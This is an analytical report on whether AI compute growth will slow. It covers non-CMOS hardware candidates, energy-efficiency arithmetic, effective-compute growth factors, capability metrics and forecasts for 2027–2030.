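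Another start-up, Normal Computing, uses continuous fluctuations. Heat makes a weight on a spring jiggle at random, and the average square of its movement is proportional to 1/stiffness, so measuring the movement is a way to calculate a reciprocal. Normal Computing's *A First Demonstration of Thermodynamic Matrix Inversion* extends this to many coupled parts. The couplings represent a matrix, and once the system settles, its fluctuations give the inverse of that matrix. But the result is an average of random samples, so ten times the accuracy takes about 100 times as many samples. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) derives general limits on how far such a machine can save energy and time without losing accuracy.

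Normal Computing first tested its CN101 chip in August 2025. ARIA, the British agency that helps fund the work, says it is still unclear how far the approach can scale.

Large speed-ups can also come mostly from the mathematics rather than the hardware. In *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling*, Chao, Tu and colleagues (2026) factored 4,891 about 33,000 times faster than a standard formulation of the problem did. Their new formulation was about 3,000 times faster than the standard one when both ran on the same ordinary processor. The special hardware contributed the remaining 11-fold speed-up, and it still generated its random numbers digitally.

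The main obstacle to using probabilistic chips for language models is that very little of the computation is random. A model with 70 billion parameters does about 140 billion operations to compute the probabilities of the next token, and then makes one random choice. Image generators need more randomness, but even for them, *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) proposes keeping the neural network on a GPU and using a probabilistic chip only for the sampling.

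### Superconducting logic

Below a certain temperature, some metals carry current with no resistance. Superconducting logic represents a 1 as a tiny voltage pulse, which a Josephson junction passes on. Each time the junction switches, it uses energy roughly equal to its current times the magnetic flux quantum, a physical constant (2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers). At 100 microamps, that is about 0.2 attojoules, compared with 47 attojoules for each switch in an H100.

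The chip has to stay at about 4 kelvin, and according to Perkowitz, removing one watt of heat at that temperature takes hundreds of watts. If it takes 300, each switching event uses 62 attojoules including cooling, more than in the H100. The comparison is a little unfair to superconductors, because the H100's figure includes its wires and superconducting wires lose almost nothing. But it shows why very low switching energy doesn't guarantee an efficient computer.

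Memory is an even larger problem. To hold one flux quantum at 100 microamps, a loop needs an inductance of about 20 picohenries, which takes roughly 20 micrometres of ordinary superconducting wire. An SRAM cell on a modern chip is less than a fifth of a micrometre across. A language model's parameters would therefore have to be stored outside the cold chip, and the cables used to load them would also carry heat to it.

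For AI, the evidence so far is mostly designs. Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic*, redesigned a generative model so that the circuit stores no intermediate results. This cut the external data the circuit needs from 28 trillion bits a second to 21 billion, although each sample takes longer. Nobody has yet measured how much energy a complete superconducting system, including its refrigerator and memory, uses on a large AI task.

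### How a hundredfold gain becomes a factor of 1.66

Suppose matrix products take 40% of an AI system's energy, and a new chip cuts the energy they use by a factor of 100. For every 100 joules the old system used, the new one uses 0.4 for matrix products and 60 for everything else. The total falls to 60.4 joules, a 1.66-fold improvement in energy efficiency. If matrix products used no energy, the improvement would still be only 1.67-fold.

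This is Amdahl's law applied to energy instead of time. If the improved part accounts for 90% of the energy used, making it a hundred times more efficient improves the whole system's efficiency by a factor of 9.2. Until that share gets close to 100%, it matters far more than the size of the gain. The power needed for frontier training has been doubling every year, so a factor of 1.66 would cover about nine months of growth.

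The share depends on how a provider uses the system, as the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model shows. The table compares the H100 with an imaginary analog chip that holds all the parameters and matches the 4.2 trillion operations per joule that Narayanan and colleagues measured. Each user has 8,192 tokens of context, both systems keep their KV caches in HBM, and memory capacity does not limit either system.

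| Joules per token | H100, one user | H100, 300 users | Analog chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the parameters | 3.9 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Matrix products | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Reading the KV cache | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Total | 4.1 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The analog chip is 38 times as efficient as a GPU serving one person, but only about twice as efficient as one serving 300. It would help most in a robot or a phone, where there is only one user. In a data centre, GPUs already achieve most of that efficiency gain by batching requests from many users.

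To save more, the new hardware would have to handle the caches too. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) proposes storing keys and values in gain cells, which hold charge and are quick to rewrite, and computing attention inside them. These circuits also distort the results, so the model has to tolerate errors in this step.

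### What replacement would require

Another kind of hardware can be useful without replacing GPUs. To replace them, it would have to both train and run models, match GPUs' accuracy, work with existing software and be manufactured in very large numbers.

| | Training | Today's language models | Manufacturing | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analog in-memory | Flash is slow to rewrite and wears out | Run with a large loss of accuracy | Existing flash and logic processes | Larger research chips |
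| Photonic | Small networks only | Small ones run | Specialised, but shares methods with optical communications | Neurophos chip, 2028 |
| Neuromorphic | Small networks only | Need a redesign | Existing chip processes | Mostly sensors and small devices |
| Probabilistic | Mostly in simulation | Need a redesign | Existing chip processes | Extropic's Z1, 2027 |
| Superconducting | None at scale | None at scale | Specialised | More design studies |

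Training is the hardest of these conditions. *Material to system-level benchmarking of CMOS-integrated RRAM with ultra-fast switching* cites predictions that analog chips could train networks 100 to 1,000 times as efficiently as GPUs. But each training step changes each parameter very slightly. If a cell has 16 levels, the smallest change it can store is a fifteenth of its range, so an update a hundred times smaller is lost. A digital copy of the parameters can record small updates, but then the system has to move data again.

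Photonic and thermodynamic computing have made some progress, but both are still a very long way from a frontier training run. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a photonic device that learned to classify images of 112 × 112 pixels. Whitelam (2026) shows in *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* how developers could train a thermodynamic computer with the same general method they use for neural networks.

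Software may be less of a barrier for inference. Meyer and colleagues connected their photonic processor to PyTorch, the programming framework that most AI researchers use. But Peddie considers software the main obstacle for photonic chips, because a buyer must rewrite programs and check that the lower precision doesn't damage the results.

On an optimistic schedule, a new chip beats GPUs in 2028 in an independent test that measures the energy a whole system uses to run a large model. In 2029, its maker sells as much capacity as 10,000 H100s. If sales then triple every year, they reach 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the size of Colossus 2 today, after about four and a half years, or in about 2034. That date falls within the range of 2033 to 2038 estimated from earlier hardware changes.

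Even this could be too early. The largest data centres have been growing 3.3-fold a year, and if that continued, a technology whose sales only triple each year would never catch up. It could become important by 2034 only if its sales grew faster or if the growth of digital computing had slowed by then. Digital chips would also become six times as efficient between 2026 and 2034 if they improved by 25% a year, and the new hardware would have to beat that across the whole system. The late 2030s seem more likely for training, since no candidate has yet trained a large model.

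Hybrid systems could arrive sooner. Neurophos and the German photonic company Q.ANT both present their chips as working alongside GPUs. Peddie thinks neither photonic nor neuromorphic chips will displace NVIDIA before 2028, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that they will do so that year.

### Why it could happen sooner

Earlier rivals to silicon never had customers like today's AI companies. Even the factor of 1.66 would help a data centre that can't get more electricity, because each gigawatt could then do the work of 1.66. If a gigawatt of AI computing earns at least $10 billion a year, the extra work would be worth at least $6.6 billion a year at a one-gigawatt site.

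Very little of that money has reached the candidates. ARIA puts Normal Computing's total funding at more than $85 million, and Extropic has signed a letter of intent with the US government for up to $75 million (Extropic, 2026). Five large technology companies are investing a total of about $700 billion this year, so they could easily increase such sums a hundredfold if a prototype convinced them. The potential for such funding is a good reason to expect faster development than in the past, though more money would not remove the noise in analog circuits.

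Researchers can also change the algorithms to suit the hardware. Jelinčič and colleagues blame the hardware lottery for the dominance of models that suit GPUs. Feng and colleagues give the best evidence that other models could suit other hardware. They tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, on the same noisy chips as Llama 3 8B. LLaDA's score fell from 70.2% to 62.8%, a much smaller loss than Llama's. Llama fixes each word as soon as it generates it, so one wrong word affects all the later ones. LLaDA first fills in the words it predicts with the highest confidence and leaves the others until it has more context.

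Doubling the rounds of refinement from 256 to 512 reduced the damage further, bringing LLaDA's score to 71.2%, within 4% of its result on digital hardware, but it also doubled the energy used per answer. Someone would also have to train a diffusion model as good as the best transformers, almost certainly on GPUs. Ma and Patterson's point about diffusion still applies, since these models would relieve the memory bottleneck on digital chips too and give buyers less reason to switch.

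Finally, AI may speed up chip design. Normal Computing's chief executive, Faris Sbahi, says the company already uses its own AI to design its chips. It planned a second chip for 2026 and a third for late 2027 or early 2028, which is quick for a small company. But faster design would shorten only part of the work. Suppose a new technology needs eight years, half for design and software and half for making chips, testing them and building factories. If AI made the first half ten times faster, the total would fall to 4.4 years, and replacement could begin to look possible around 2031.

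That estimate assumes a very large speed-up, and makers of digital chips can use the same tools. They also face new, well-funded competitors. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026) reported that the company's first custom inference chip can do more work per unit of power and respond faster. If AI speeds up all chip design equally, the new hardware will arrive sooner but will have to compete with better digital chips.

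## What does each view imply for AI in the next few years?

If AI chips stopped improving now, while spending kept growing and algorithms kept improving at recent rates, developers would need about 4.8 years to gain as much effective compute as they would otherwise gain in four. If spending stopped growing too, they would need almost nine years. The Malthusian view therefore has large consequences for AI by 2030 only if shortages also limit how many chips companies can buy and run, or if slower growth in compute slows down algorithms. Schumpeterians expect new hardware, but it will probably arrive too late to make much difference before 2030.

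### Three sources of growth

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report from Google DeepMind, splits the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of each FLOP. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the report rounds down to 10.

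Four years of growth at 11.25-fold a year make 11.25⁴, or about 16,000. If one of the factors stops, the time needed to reach the same point is

years = ln(16,000) / ln(remaining growth a year)

| | Growth a year | Growth in four years | Years to reach 16,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three continue | 11.25-fold | 16,000-fold | 4.0 |
| Chips stop improving | 7.5-fold | 3,200-fold | 4.8 |
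| Spending stops growing | 4.5-fold | 410-fold | 6.4 |
| Both stop | 3-fold | 81-fold | 8.8 |

Better chips matter least because their factor is the smallest. They would matter even less if algorithms were improving sixfold a year, an estimate the report also cites. Four years of progress would then take 4.6 years without better chips, and seven years if spending also stopped growing.

Hardware and spending together give 3.75-fold growth in compute, less than the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures for training. Longer training runs, which add a factor of 1.4, explain most of the difference (3.75 × 1.4 = 5.25). Runs can't keep getting longer for many more years, so future growth will probably be closer to 3.75-fold than fivefold.

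By the same formula, a sudden tenfold gain in hardware would equal about one year of progress at the present rate, and the 207-fold gain that CMOS may still have left would equal 2.2 years. Both figures overstate the benefit, because developers would first have to buy and install the new hardware. A breakthrough would matter more after other growth had stopped: if only algorithms were still improving, a tenfold gain would equal just over two years of progress at that slower rate.

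### From compute to capability

Effective compute is useful for forecasting only if it predicts what AI can do. One measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) finds that this score rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

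If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, 11.25-fold growth should add about 16 points a year. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The two figures may be close partly by luck, because the growth rates are rough and comparing models can overstate the effect of compute if the models trained with more compute also had better algorithms.

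One point is a small improvement. Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. If chips stopped improving, progress would slow from 16 points a year to 13, and the slowdown would be hard to notice at first.

The other common measure is the time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used nearly the same algorithms, so compute explains most of the differences between them. Ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as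 long.

At that rate, 11.25-fold growth in effective compute would triple the time horizon each year, or double it every seven and a half months. METR measured a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. But in January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic later put it at roughly four months. Compute growth did not speed up to match, so something else must have contributed, probably the new methods for training reasoning models. A forecast of time horizons based only on compute could miss another change of that kind.

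### Do the three factors depend on each other?

Multiplying the factors assumes that each would keep growing if another stopped. That is doubtful, especially for algorithms, because researchers test new ideas by running experiments on AI chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

Whitfill and colleagues model this dependence. They write A for algorithmic efficiency and E for the compute used in experiments, and assume that

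improvement in A per year ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. In the long run, therefore,

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

One estimate of λ/β at OpenAI is 0.95. If compute for experiments grows 3.75-fold a year, algorithms should improve 3.75^0.95 = 3.5-fold a year, close to DeepMind's figure of threefold. If compute stops growing, algorithmic progress gradually fades.

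The table compares this assumption with the earlier one. It starts from a threefold improvement in algorithms so that the present trend is the same in both columns.

| | Algorithms keep their pace | Algorithms slow in proportion to compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three continue | 4.0 years; 16 points a year | 4.0 years; 16 points a year |
| Chips stop improving | 4.8 years; 13 points | 5.8 years; 11 points |
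| Spending stops growing | 6.4 years; 10 points | 13 years; 5 points |
| Both stop | 8.8 years; 7 points | Progress fades towards zero |

The right-hand column is the strongest version of the Malthusian case, and it is probably somewhat too pessimistic because it leaves out researchers, who can still think of ideas when compute is scarce. But including them makes only a small difference. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

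Algorithmic improvements may also need large training runs to be useful at all. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past improvements helped large runs much more than small ones. They describe an extreme case in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising only A to 100 leaves capability at 100, while raising both to 100 increases it to 10,000.

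However, researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were scarce, they would have good reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as many university groups already do. Nobody knows how much this change would recover.

A slowdown might also take a while to affect algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to adjust within months when compute is growing fast, and somewhat more slowly during a slowdown. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff altogether, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, while the companies learned to make better use of what they had.

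Expensive power could reduce spending on chips, but its direct effect is small. Doubling the electricity price would raise the five-year cost of a large site by 9–17%, according to the earlier figures. A company with a fixed budget would get that much less computing, which is equivalent to losing two to three and a half weeks of growth in effective compute. Local opposition and long waits for power matter much more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local objections.

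Spending also depends on how well AI sells. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. If models improve more slowly than investors expect, companies may have to cut their budgets, and having less compute then slows progress further. This feedback makes both very fast and very slow progress more likely than the simple multiplication suggests.

### Other ways to make AI more capable

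DeepMind's report is mainly about how AI could go from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it describes roughly as a system more capable than large organisations of people. It sets out four pathways to ASI, which could all happen at once. The last column of the table is an inference from the evidence above.

| Pathway | Main uncertainty | Likely effect of slower growth in compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
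| Scaling up present methods | Whether money, energy and data can keep up | Slows it directly |
| New AI methods | Nobody can predict when they will appear | Fewer and smaller experiments, but more reason to look |
| Many AI agents working together | How well large groups can coordinate | Fewer agents can run at once |
| AI improving AI | Whether the gains build on each other or fade | Less compute to test the AI's ideas |

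The report predicts that true paradigm shifts in AI will come in response to a ceiling on present methods, and mentions neuromorphic and analog hardware as possibilities. This is close to the Schumpeterian view, including the claim about scarcity that Schumpeter himself didn't make. The report also says that memory bandwidth and links between chips could cause diminishing returns to scaling unless new hardware or better links appear.

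The third pathway weakens the connection between hardware and the abilities of any one model. Even if individual systems stopped improving at about human level, companies could use more effective compute to run far more copies, and perhaps organise them into groups that solve problems no single copy could. DeepMind compares this with the roughly 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed to keep up Moore's law. If effective compute grew 11.25-fold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 14 months, but those researchers would still have to wait for physical experiments and new factories.

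DeepMind also lists seven possible bottlenecks, and only one of them, the growing demand for money and natural resources, is mainly about physical supply. The others are:

- Developers may run out of good training data.
- Large neural networks may never reach AGI.
- AI research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out.
- Models trained on human ideas may be unable to form fundamentally new ones.
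- Researchers may be unable to test systems that outperform people.
- Governments or companies may slow development deliberately.

Any of these could flatten a chart of AI progress around 2028. A slowdown would therefore support the Malthusian view only if companies wanted more compute and couldn't get it.

### Could AI research sustain its own growth?

If AI systems became good enough at AI research, progress might continue even with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this feedback would have to be. AI progress would speed up by itself if

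return to research × research gain per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people and compute. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The remaining condition is that one extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

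The recent figure seems to be lower. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, compared with almost no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Spread over 16 ECI points, that is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, but that the gain from each point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

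Another experiment points the other way. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run brought little further gain. Human contributors could keep improving the program for about $2,500 per 1%.

For now, AI research still depends on growth in compute and staff. If the figure passed 15%, a shortage of chips might matter less than Malthusians expect, unless AI researchers needed ever more compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey in which experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%.

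### Forecasts of a slowdown in compute

The best-known forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024), is two years old. It examined power, chip manufacturing, data and network delays, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It predicted that power would become the first limit and chip production the next. The order may be different, because AI chips need memory, which currently looks scarcer than power.

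A training run of this size still looks plausible. It would use 400 times Grok 4's training compute, a level that fivefold yearly growth from July 2025 would reach in spring 2029. If no run larger than Grok 4's has happened yet and growth resumes from late 2026, the date moves to mid-2030. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, again concluded that growth could continue until 2030. It named a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

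Epoch AI has also published a more pessimistic argument. Its article on lead times estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result:

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Rent GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy GPUs | Half a year |
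| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large site and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $300 billion | Build new chip factories | 4–5 years |

Investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so growth slows when projects take longer to build. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute, then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, would reach a trillion dollars around 2030 if the trend continued, or around 2035 if lead times grew longer.

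The slowdown has hardly begun. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. But OpenAI's forecasts of its data centre capacity imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year to 2027, down from threefold between 2023 and 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the total computing power of AI chips sold has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than that for a while if the leading companies buy a larger share of the chips or use more of their own for training. Once their share has risen, further scaling would require an economic transformation, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

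*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that funding will limit scaling. The cost of a leading training system has grown 2.35-fold a year, and at that rate it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay calls the 2028 figure barely plausible, and the 2030 figure impossible unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, or about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022–2028 would then take 22 years, until 2050.

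Even the $140 billion system may be late. At Abilene's cost of roughly $40 billion for 1.2 GW, it would need about 4.2 GW. The largest single site due in 2028 would have 2.3 GW, so a developer would have to combine several sites.

The essay may be too pessimistic about the years after 2028. One commenter calculates growth from supply, with factories making 1.3 times as much AI silicon each year and each square millimetre computing 1.2 times as fast. Together these give 1.56-fold growth a year, so the next 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045. Lower chip prices could also help, but the essay's author replies that removing nearly all of NVIDIA's profit margin would save less than three years and could happen only once.

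Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for an 80% success rate is seven years, because AI reaches that rate later and more of the remaining progress has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

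This forecast of 2033 already looks too late. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 more doublings. That would happen in early 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, as it used to, or in spring 2027 if it doubles every four. Both dates fall before OpenAI's compute growth is due to slow. This extrapolation goes well beyond what METR's tasks can test, but a delay until 2033 would now require a sharp slowdown for some other reason.

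### What has happened since December 2025?

In December 2025, Dettmers forecast that only one or two years of scaling remained. Capability has kept rising since then. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the rate since late 2024.

METR's time horizons have become less useful for detecting a slowdown. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current set of tasks has too few long ones. Several more months of rapid progress could therefore look much the same on its chart as several months of no progress.

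Progress so far can't refute a forecast of a limit in 2027, because people who expect that limit also expected 2026 to go well. Suppose someone thinks the Malthusian and opposing forecasts are equally likely. If normal progress in 2026 had a 90% chance under the Malthusian forecast and a 95% chance under the other, seeing it should lower their confidence in the Malthusian forecast only from 50% to 49%. If normal progress through 2029 had a 20% chance under the Malthusian forecast and an 80% chance under the other, seeing it should lower their confidence from 50% to 20%.

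Models also lag about two years behind new chips, and developers then need more time to serve the models at a reasonable price. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that most models so far have been smaller than even the training systems of 2024 would justify, and that the hardware that companies finish installing in 2026 will make full-sized models easy to serve. The memory shortage that began in late 2025 may therefore mainly affect models released in 2027 or 2028.

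Similarly, the commenter who expects algorithmic progress to slow gradually thinks that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, the effect on AI progress will become obvious only around 2031 or 2032.

### Cheaper AI without a better frontier

Frontier capability means what the best system can do, even at a very high price. What AI can do for a few dollars will affect most people sooner, and it can improve quickly even if frontier capability stops improving.

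DeepMind estimates that even if spending did not grow, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold annual drop, work that uses $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The report cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen even faster since 2023, between 5-fold and 13-fold a year, partly because providers compete.

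If chips stopped improving but algorithms kept improving at their current pace, costs would still fall threefold a year. A task that cost $1,000 at the start of 2027 would cost $37 at the start of 2030, compared with $16 if costs fell fourfold a year. So even under the Malthusian view, the number of people and companies using AI could change greatly. Expensive memory could slow the fall in prices for a year or two, and algorithms might improve less if compute for experiments stopped growing.

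Cheaper versions of today's AI won't be enough for some purposes. DeepMind gives the example of cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders would both keep wanting the best system available. More advanced models may also need so much more compute that the cost of useful work falls slowly, even while the cost of a fixed task falls fast.

### What each view predicts for 2027 to 2030

Neither view has an agreed set of forecasts, so the table gives approximate ones based on the arguments for each. It separates the Schumpeterian view from steady improvement by incumbents because the latter could keep AI on trend without a new hardware paradigm.

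| | Malthusian | Steady improvement | Schumpeterian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest training run by the start of 2030 | 3–7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2–7 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Set by present chips |
| Growth in compute a year after 2028 | 1.6-fold or less | 2.5-fold or more | Slows, then restarts in the 2030s |
| Compute per dollar after Rubin | Improves little | Rises about 40% a year | Slows, so buyers look elsewhere |
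| ECI gain a year, once the effect reaches new models | 5–10 points | 13–16 points | 5–10 points until new hardware arrives |
| Non-CMOS or analog AI hardware | Small specialised uses | Small specialised uses | Beats GPUs in a full test by 2028; sells as much capacity as 10,000 H100s in 2029 |

The low figure in the first row assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2027 and then stops. The high Malthusian figure adds one year of slower growth to the 2028 system in *Slowdown After 2028*. The range for steady improvement runs from Sevilla et al.'s forecast to continued fivefold annual growth.

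The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of about 25, equivalent to 21 ECI points. If compute stopped growing at the end of 2027 but algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the best models would be a little more than a year behind the trend by the start of 2030. If algorithms also stopped improving, the gap would be about 35 points, or two years. The gap would keep widening after 2030, so the two views differ far more about the 2030s than about the next few years.

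Before 2030, the most useful evidence about the Schumpeterian view will come from tests and sales of new hardware, because even the view's optimistic schedule doesn't have it replacing current hardware until about 2034. A Malthusian slowdown will also show up in purchases before it shows up in models. Gas turbines take three to four years to arrive, so companies that want new ones running in 2030 have to order them in 2026 or 2027.
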